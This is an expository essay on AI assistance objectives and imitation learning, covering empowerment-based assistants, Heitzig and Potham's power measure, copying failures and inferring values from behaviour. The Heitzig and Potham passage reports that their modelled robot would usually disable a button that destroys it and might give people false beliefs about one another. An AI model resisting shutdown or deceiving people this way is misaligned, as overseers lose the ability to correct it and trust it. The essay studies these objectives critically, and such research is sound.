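An assistant can clear one person's path by blocking someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three moves and compared it with what the bystander would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

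Across 400 random layouts, bystanders lost influence in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on what the assistant could do and what it trained for. The highest figures come from assistants that inferred the user's goal:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
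| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the top two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the bottom row, the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

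Empowerment assistants still did harm. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and, because it couldn't pull them back, stayed on that goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant with a definite goal to serve didn't do this, perhaps because serving that goal took it elsewhere.

Some of these losses are failures to help. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant doesn't move the box because the user never needs to go there. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as taking influence away. The grids were also very crowded, which makes conflicts more likely than in most real settings. Still, the results are a serious problem for any assistant that gives weight to only one person, whether or not it infers goals.

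The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, which Yang and colleagues tried with equal weights for both people. In the 106 layouts where an ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and it is unclear how to decide how much weight a bystander should get.

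### Options that people want to use up

Having more options doesn't always make someone better off, because using one option often means losing the others. Suppose each of the four doors in the hall locks behind whoever goes through it, and an assistant earns 2 points for every minute the person has 2 bits of choice. The assistant earns 20 points if the person hesitates for ten minutes, and nothing more once they have picked a room. It therefore has the same incentive to delay the person as the hovering copilot had.

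The same problem arises with money, which gives people options but which they want in order to spend. An assistant rewarded only for what people could still buy would do best if they never bought anything. People also give up options on purpose when they marry, have children or retire. An assistant that maximised their empowerment indefinitely would have an incentive to talk them out of these choices.

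One defence is to use empowerment only for the distant future. Health, money and knowledge help with nearly any long-term goal, so an assistant can help someone gain them without knowing which goal that person will choose. Short-term goals, such as what someone wants for lunch, are much easier to learn by asking or watching. This is a reasonable way to help a student who hasn't chosen a career. But the assistant still has to infer short-term goals, and the approach doesn't settle when the person should start using the resources they have built up.

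The number of bits also doesn't measure how important a choice is. Someone choosing among 1,024 shades of white paint has 10 bits of empowerment over the colour of a wall, while someone deciding whether to have a dangerous operation has 1 bit.

### Measuring the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix several of these problems by measuring people's ability to attain goals. Their robot has a list of goals that people might have, and a model of how people act when they have each one. Unlike the assistant in an assistance game, it never estimates which goal a particular person has. The power of person $h$ in state $s$ is

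$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $C_h^{g}(s)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they had it, with a discount for delay. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$.

For the hall, we count only the four rooms as possible goals and ignore the discount. If the person can reach any room for certain, the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits, as before. If each attempt works only half the time, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and their power is 0 bits, the same as if they had one room they could always reach.

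A copy that goes through the third door because of the person's past behaviour also leaves them with 0 bits. It picks that door whatever they want today, so they can attain only one of the four goals. A copy that could read the person's mind and always took the door they wanted that day would give them 2 bits by the same formula, because they would attain any of the four goals, although their own actions would change nothing. Heitzig and Potham's robot can't see people's goals, so this case doesn't arise in their model, but it shows that the formula measures whether people can attain their goals, which is different from whether their own actions matter.

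The formula also allows for human error. A robot that maximised the 2005 measure would offer people as many options as possible, but people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. For example, someone choosing lunch might be about 7.4 times as likely to pick the dish they want as any one of the others.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
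| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

The robot would offer this person six dishes, and they would pick the wrong one four times in ten. People who choose more carefully would get longer menus, until they too picked the wrong dish almost half the time. That seems a poor way to treat someone who knows what they want. Raising $\zeta$ to 10 would prevent the mistakes, but only by cutting this person's menu to one dish.

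The formula gives a better result for confirmations. Suppose people say the wrong thing one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1%. A person's ability to get what they mean is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks them to confirm once. Asking twice is slightly worse, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

### Protecting the person with the fewest options

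To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to whoever has least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The larger $\xi$ is, the more weight the formula gives to the least powerful. If $\xi = 1$ and a user and a bystander have 2 bits each, the sum is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, so $P$ is 1. If an assistant then raises the user to 10 bits and lowers the bystander to 0, their combined total rises from 4 bits to 10, but $P$ falls to about 0.

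At this setting, no gain to the user could make up for the bystander dropping from 2 bits to 1. With $\xi = 2$, if four people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other three can compensate. This would discourage the harm that Yang and colleagues found, provided the robot counts the bystander at all. It could also stop an assistant from greatly helping thousands of people because one person would lose a small choice. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it as a way of giving everyone minimal rights.

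The analysis of such a robot uses simple models and no experiments. In these models, the robot would usually let people pause it but would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently end its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead them to a worse result.

Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot would do these things only when they increased people's power as the formula measures it, so they aren't sure the behaviour is undesirable. But they expect the formula to miss important aspects of power, so their robot favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Someone who discovered such a mistake would want the button to work. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

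Their measure also depends on the list of goals. If the list contains 1,024 shades of white paint, the paint still counts for 10 bits and the operation for 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updates the weights as it learns. With equal weights, the robot would just empower people. With all the weight on one goal, it would act as an assistant that had inferred what they want. The weights would make shades that nobody would ask for count less, but the robot would have to guess people's goals again.

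## Why matching behaviour can miss what the person was trying to do

The four positions disagree first about whether matching a person's behaviour more closely also brings a system closer to the result the person wants. We can assume for now that nobody doubts what that result should be, such as stacked blocks, a working program or a car that stays on the road. A system that copies the person can still fail to achieve it, and sometimes a more accurate copy falls further short.

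### A robot that can only stack slowly

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that always stacks slowly matches them in 0% of trials. The person fails in 5% of trials, so a robot that always fails matches them in 5%. By this measure, the robot that always fails is a better copy than the one that completes the task slowly.

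Researchers often compare policies by their KL divergence, which also appears in the penalty that holds a reinforced model near its starting point. For two policies $p$ and $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum runs over the possible actions $x$, and weights each one by how often $p$ takes it. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if $p$ ever does something that $q$ never does. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the answer, so there are two ways to compare the robot with the person. With the robot as $p$ and the person as $q$, the results are:

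| What the robot does | Trials that match the person | Divergence from robot to person | Piles stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Fails half the time, stacks slowly half the time | 2.5% | infinite | 50% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

With the person as $p$, the divergence is infinite in every row, because the person usually stacks fast and the robot never does. The imitation objective uses this direction. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that maximising the likelihood of a record means minimising the divergence from expert to learner. The objective therefore can't rank the three robots here.

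A small change to the example makes the two directions disagree. Suppose one in a hundred of the robot's attempts happens to finish in three seconds. If the robot tries to stack with probability $t$ and otherwise knocks the pile over, the imitation objective is

$$0.95 \log(0.01\,t) + 0.05 \log(1-t)$$

which is highest at $t = 0.95$. The robot now stacks the blocks in 95% of trials, nearly always slowly, and knocks them over on purpose in the rest. Measured from the robot to the person, the divergence would still favour failing every time. Christiano's example therefore works best against measures that forbid a copy to do anything the person wouldn't. Unfortunately, that prohibition was the main attraction of copying.

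The imitation objective can also fail when the expert behaves in several distinct ways. Osa and colleagues note that minimising the divergence from expert to learner averages over these behaviours, while minimising it from learner to expert settles on one. Suppose a driver avoids a rock by steering left half the time and right half the time. If the copy can represent only one steering angle with some spread around it, the imitation objective points that angle at the rock. A copy that can represent two separate options avoids this.

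One fix is to ignore time and compare only whether the pile stood. The slow robot could then match the person perfectly. But somebody has to decide that time doesn't matter, and the demonstrations alone don't show that.

Christiano suggests going back to maximising a score. A rater could judge how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, for example giving a slow stack 0.9 and a collapse 0. Or developers could infer the person's goal and reward outcomes. Neither method fits the imitation objective, because the robot learns to do something that no demonstration contains. Christiano accepts that this gives up any guarantee that the robot will do only what the person would do, and says we don't want that guarantee anyway. He is less comfortable with maximisation, and would still like to fix direct imitation.

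One fix that still relies on imitation is to record the person operating the robot by remote control. Someone moving the robot's slow arm would presumably take ten seconds too, so the robot could copy them. This works when the imitator lacks speed or strength, but helps less when it lacks understanding, as a small model might if it had to copy a person working with thousands of assistants.

### Copying the mistakes along with the skill

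A copy with all of a person's abilities will also reproduce their errors. Computer code is a good place to look for this because a bug is clearly a mistake, whereas a lapse of self-control leaves doubt about what the person wanted.

The best-known evidence comes from Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public Python code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested it on 158 short programming problems. For 30 of these, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. Before each test problem, the prompt included three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none.

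Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy solutions, and the drop in quality was greater for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues considered whether the drop occurred because the input was unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to explain much, because public code is full of similar bugs.

Given buggy examples, larger models still wrote more correct programs overall than smaller ones, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but they fell further short of what they could do with clean examples. In the training data, buggy code probably tends to come before more buggy code, so predicting another bug is often accurate, even though a programmer who has made one mistake wants correct code next.

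Later studies found related problems, though not always for the same reason. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models half-written programs with a flaw that would break the finished program unless the completion worked around it. The flaw reduced their success rate from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. But the models often wrote the same completion they would have written without the flaw, so they seem to have overlooked the mistake instead of imitating its author.

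In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat programmers' mistakes exactly. They gave seven models the code that came before each of 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects, then compared the line each model wrote next with the faulty and corrected versions. On average, a model wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. About 44% of the bugs were identical to the original programmer's, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. GPT-4 wrote the correct line 12% of the time where the original code had a bug, compared with 30% in ordinary code.

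These bugs are public, so the models may have memorised some of them. Repeating a memorised bug would be the most literal kind of imitation, but it would not show that a model writes carelessly because the code around it is careless, as Codex seemed to. The seven models also date from 2024 or earlier. Guo and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did well, although they were too slow to complete code as someone types. The results are therefore weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026, which can run a program and correct it before returning it.

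Chen and colleagues proposed that developers remove buggy code from the training data, or label the data by quality and ask the model for high-quality code. Developers could also train the model further on programs that have passed automatic checks, since few people can write bug-free code on request. These methods still train the model to imitate, but developers use their knowledge that programs should work to select or label the examples. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe methods that give less weight to demonstrations estimated to be unreliable. Chen and colleagues' last proposal was to use reinforcement, rewarding the model when people judge its code correct and helpful.

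Copying only the successes can also fail. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the record comes from people who pick at random. They win a quarter of the games they open with a diamond and half of those they open with a heart, so two-thirds of the winning games open with a heart. A model that copies the winners will also open with a heart two-thirds of the time, and will win two-thirds of its games. That is better than the random players, who win three-eighths, but worse than always picking diamonds, which would win every game. The model usually avoids opening with a diamond because most of the people who did so went on to pick a heart,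 even though the model itself would have followed with two more diamonds.

If developers keep retraining the model on its own winning games, the share that open with a diamond rises from one-third to one-half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths, and eventually approaches one. By then the model is copying only its own games, selected by score, which is much closer to reinforcement than to copying a person.

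### When the record leaves out the reason

A record of what someone did may not show why they did it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on.

Training doesn't correct this because the rule "brake if the light is already on" matches the driver in almost every frame. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver stops ten times, braking for 20 frames each time. The rule is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the frame when the driver releases the brake, so it is right in 980 frames, or 98%. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes.

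Hiding the dashboard would force the network to rely on its view of the road. More information can therefore make a copy worse, even if it improves its predictions. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which other researchers trained two networks with the same design but gave only one of them the car's recent path.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
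| Error in predicting recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the network that predicted less well did better on all three measures of actual driving. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simple video games when they added the player's previous action to the screen. In Pong, the copy that saw the previous action predicted the expert better but scored lower.

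Their fix starts by training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, so that it contains a policy that uses the brake light and one that doesn't. To choose between these policies, the developers can find situations where the policies would act differently and ask the expert what to do, which is still imitation and takes far fewer questions than standard methods. Or they can let the policies drive and keep those that earn the most reward, so that the choice depends on results even though the policies were learned by copying.

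Sometimes a model trained to copy a person lacks information the person had. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model trained on many such games, but not shown the tip, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

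When the model plays, it has no tip, so it picks a box at random and then predicts what is inside. In the record, the opened box always held the prize, so the model gives the prize a probability of 1. The correct probability is one half. The model is treating its own guess as though an informed expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

The same thing can happen in text. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses Maxwell. In most human writing, a confident statement like this comes from someone who knew, so once the name is in the text, the model may go on to write as if Maxwell were the author. A larger model or more of the same data won't fix this, because the model is correctly predicting how the people who wrote the data would continue.

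*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake light and the boxes as versions of one problem, in which a hidden cause affects both the expert's action and what the copy observes. A hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. The prize's location determines which box the expert opens and what the expert finds there.

The repair that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which carry no information about anything that came before them:

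$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the location of the prize. The model guesses a location, does what the expert would do if the guess were right, and learns only from what it finds. After finding a frog once, it chooses the other box next time.

This is still imitation, because every action is what the expert would do in some possible case. But somebody has to specify what causes what, or train the model with an expert who can see the hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions and their consequences also removes the delusion, without an expert. They point out that developers already do something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If nothing relevant is hidden, no repair is needed, because the copy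 can act as the expert would and for the same reason.

### Small errors over a long task

Even a copy that attends to the right things will sometimes make mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of making none is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The errors may not matter if the copy recovers from each one immediately. But an error can lead to a situation the person never got into, so the record contains no example of what to do next.

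Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert meets, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the total cost, with each step costing at most 1. Then

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The copy has $T$ chances to go wrong, and each error can spoil up to $T$ steps. The table shows the average number of wrong steps at an error rate of 0.1% for a copy that recovers at once and one that never recovers.

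| Steps | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the damage if the copy recovers and nearly quadruples it if it doesn't.

The standard fix is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The copy performs the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the copy reached. Developers add these answers to the record, retrain the copy and repeat. In tests, the copies learned to steer in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros.

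With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If a car drifts towards the edge of the road, an expert can steer it back, so $u$ is small. If it drives off a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger then gives no improvement. DAgger is still imitation, but it needs an expert available throughout training. With a real car, putting the expert in the situations that a half-trained copy gets into may also be unsafe.

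Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary copying can do much better than the older analysis suggested. Instead of multiplying an error rate per step by the number of steps, they compared whole runs of the copy with whole runs of the expert. With $n$ demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ policies to choose from and a total reward of at most $R$, the copy's shortfall is at most about

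$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

The length of the task now appears only through $R$. For a task of 100 steps worth one point each, with 1,000 demonstrations and a million possible policies, the older analysis limits the loss to 138 points, which is more than the 100 available, while the newer one limits it to 1.4. Both figures leave out constant factors. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's relative shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer.

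The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose limit still holds for a copy with a given error rate per step. It shows that the imitation objective, which trains on the log-probability of the recorded actions, can keep the chance of leaving the expert's path low over a whole run. But this strong version of the result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy covers every step, and that the copy can represent the expert exactly.

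The last assumption fails for Christiano's robot, and probably for any language model trained on the whole range of human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies copies that can only approximate the expert. It proves that the trained copy's error can exceed that of the best available copy by a factor proportional to the length of the task. This can happen with any training method that adds up a separate loss for each token or step. Other methods avoid the problem in principle, but the one analysed in the paper is impractical.

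Robots have a further difficulty, because a steering angle or a grip can be slightly wrong in endless ways. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable on its own. They grow because the copy reacts to the results of its own small errors. An error that doubles at every step is about a thousand times larger after ten steps.

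Many robots now predict a short sequence of actions at a time, which reduces this growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a policy that chooses each action from slightly older observations gets the same reduction, so committing to a sequence isn't essential. Another fix is to record demonstrations from a wider range of situations, including ones the expert would normally avoid. Both are still imitation, which can work well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee success once a robot acts alone, but reports that copying human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement methods in the same comparison could not.

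Recorded demonstrations are least reliable when the expert's own actions are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from such recordings can need exponentially more data as the task gets longer. One of its bounds contains the factor $1/(1-\eta)^{H+2}$, where $\eta$ measures the noise and $H$ is the number of steps. With 5% noise, that factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. The paper instead favours on-policy distillation, in which the copy makes its own attempts and learns from the expert's feedback on them. Someone who makes occasional mistakes may therefore do better to correct a copy's attempts than to record more demonstrations.

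## Whether behaviour shows what a person values

A bug is easy to call a mistake because everyone agrees on what the program should do. What a person wants, even in small matters, is harder to establish, and a developer may have only a record of their behaviour as evidence. Copying and goal inference both depend on that record, so both have a problem if it fits more than one account of what the person values.

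The ten lunches show the problem in a small sum. On reading A, the person wants salad every day and lapses 40% of the time. On reading B, the person wants variety and orders salad 60% of the time. If we treat each day's order as independent, the probability of the six salads and four pastries is the same on both readings:

$$P(\text{record} \mid A) = P(\text{record} \mid B) = 0.6^6 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.0012$$

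Suppose an assistant starts out 50% sure of each. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(A \mid \text{record}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.0012}{0.5 \times 0.0012 + 0.5 \times 0.0012} = 0.5$$

The assistant has learned nothing about which reading is right. It would still be at 50% after a thousand lunches with 600 salads, although it could then predict the person's orders very well.

Other kinds of evidence can show which reading is more likely. If people answer such questions correctly nine times in ten, asking the person raises the probability of the reading they name from 50% to 90%. The assistant could also watch for regret. Suppose people who have lapsed complain after 70% of their pastries, and people who like variety complain after 10%. One complaint raises the probability of reading A to 87.5%, and complaints after three of the four pastries raise it to 99%.

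But the figures of 70% and 10% are assumptions about how people express regret, and they can't be inferred from the lunches. Some people complain about every pastry because they think they ought to feel guilty. If people who like variety complain as often as people who lapse, the complaints don't help to tell the two groups apart.

### Any goal fits, with the right mistakes

The problem is much more general than the lunch order example. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $p$ is a planner and $R$ is a reward function. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

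Suppose we discover that our diner always orders salad after a good night's sleep and pastry after a bad one. That looks like evidence of lapses, but all of these pairs produce exactly the same orders:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Salad every day | Well when rested, badly when tired |
| Salad when rested, pastry when tired | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | From a fixed habit that ignores what they want |
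| Pastry when rested, salad when tired | As badly as possible every time |
| Pastry every day | Badly when rested, well when tired |

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for every reward there is a planner that produces that policy. Observing more situations doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action.

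Most of the rows in the table are silly, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that this doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, written $K$. Their argument has two steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A description of the pair is therefore also a description of the behaviour, give or take a few bits, so no pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself.
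2. Anyone who has the behaviour can turn it into a pair by adding one short sentence, "the person wants to do exactly this, and does it". This is the second row of the table, and it is hardly longer than the behaviour.

If each conversion costs at most $c$ bits, then for any compatible pair $(p, R)$,

$$K(\text{second row}) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c$$

The second row is therefore always among the simplest explanations. The third and fourth rows are too, for the same reason.

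Suppose, for illustration, that the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and $c$ is 100. The explanation in the second row then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. If the true account of the person's goals and biases takes 1,001,000 bits, it is at least 900 bits longer, so a rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit makes the second row's explanation at least $2^{900}$ times as probable as the true one.

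Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but don't prove, that the true account is longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how big each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true account would have to include details like that.

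The last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. It reverses both the goal and the planner of the first row, so it predicts the same behaviour. Specifying both reversals takes only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite. Designing a programming language in which the true account is very short would require already knowing that account.

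A milder ambiguity also exists that has nothing to do with mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even the behaviour of a near-optimal chooser determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state. If we add five points for entering the café and subtract them on leaving, the person's best choices stay the same. Mindermann and Armstrong note that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. More environments may not be enough if the agent makes mistakes.

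People can judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behaviour that no one could deduce from observation alone. The theorem shows that inference is impossible without such assumptions, but not how few would be enough.

A language model has been trained on many human judgements of this kind, so it could probably rule out the fourth row of the table immediately. Developers who rely on this have chosen to trust people's written judgements, which are not always consistent. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

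### Unlimited data about a person

Christiano makes a similar argument without the mathematics in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this version easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it remains wide open.

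A complete table of a person's behaviour would include every sigh and their answer to every question anyone could ask them, but someone would still have to decide which answers to believe.

Christiano argues that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, does not help here, because a more accurate model of the person is a better copy, and a perfect one repeats everything they do. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of their mistakes, so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to discard. He calls this error model "the main affair". Two error models can predict the same actions but differ completely in which ones they count as errors, as readings A and B do.

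Christiano doubts that science will simply discover the right model of how people's behaviour relates to their values. People are not rational agents with some random noise added, and he expects that describing how they depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue.

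He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. A program can learn where a driver is going and treat a missed turn as a mistake, but he doesn't expect the same method to work for designing a city or running a company. The successes of goal inference on flights and meals therefore shouldn't be dismissed, but they may not extend to larger decisions.

### Two selves and one record of clicks

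Sometimes a person's own desires conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach.

Their model applies this to an online platform. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self gets any benefit that counts. Four numbers describe a visit:

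- $v$ is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, while the reflective self is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

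A visit has two phases. The reflective self gains $v - W$ per item until it has had enough. After that, the person stays only while the impulsive self is hooked, and loses $W$ per item. The average number of items and the average benefit are

$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't visit at all. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give these results:

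| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the person's interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

The average visit is the same length in the second and third rows, but the benefit is nine times as large in one as in the other. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making content more moreish and changes nothing else, visits get longer until the person suddenly stops using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the setting with the longest visits gives the user no benefit.

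The platform in the model aims only to make users better off, but it fails because it treats what they do as what they want. An assistant that inferred goals this way would have the same problem, and a copy of the user would keep scrolling. But the model doesn't imply that everything people find hard to put down is bad for them. If more compelling items are also more valuable, some increase in $p$ can raise the benefit.

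Kleinberg and colleagues openly stipulate in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. This is the kind of normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong had in mind.

### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, now X. They recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering.

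Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. They also reported how it made them feel. These are the differences between the engagement ranking and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
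| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |

By people's own account, the engagement ranking did slightly better than a plain list for tweets in general, but worse for political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets it showed them.

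The researchers also ranked the roughly 20 tweets by people's answers. This list contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. People may therefore say they want calmer content without being any more open-minded.

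The study took place at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also can't show which signal was closer to people's values. Someone who enjoys political arguments may say in a survey that they dislike them because that is the respectable answer.

A more recent study suggests that it matters which behaviour a system learns from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They compared the users' values with those in the posts using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other.

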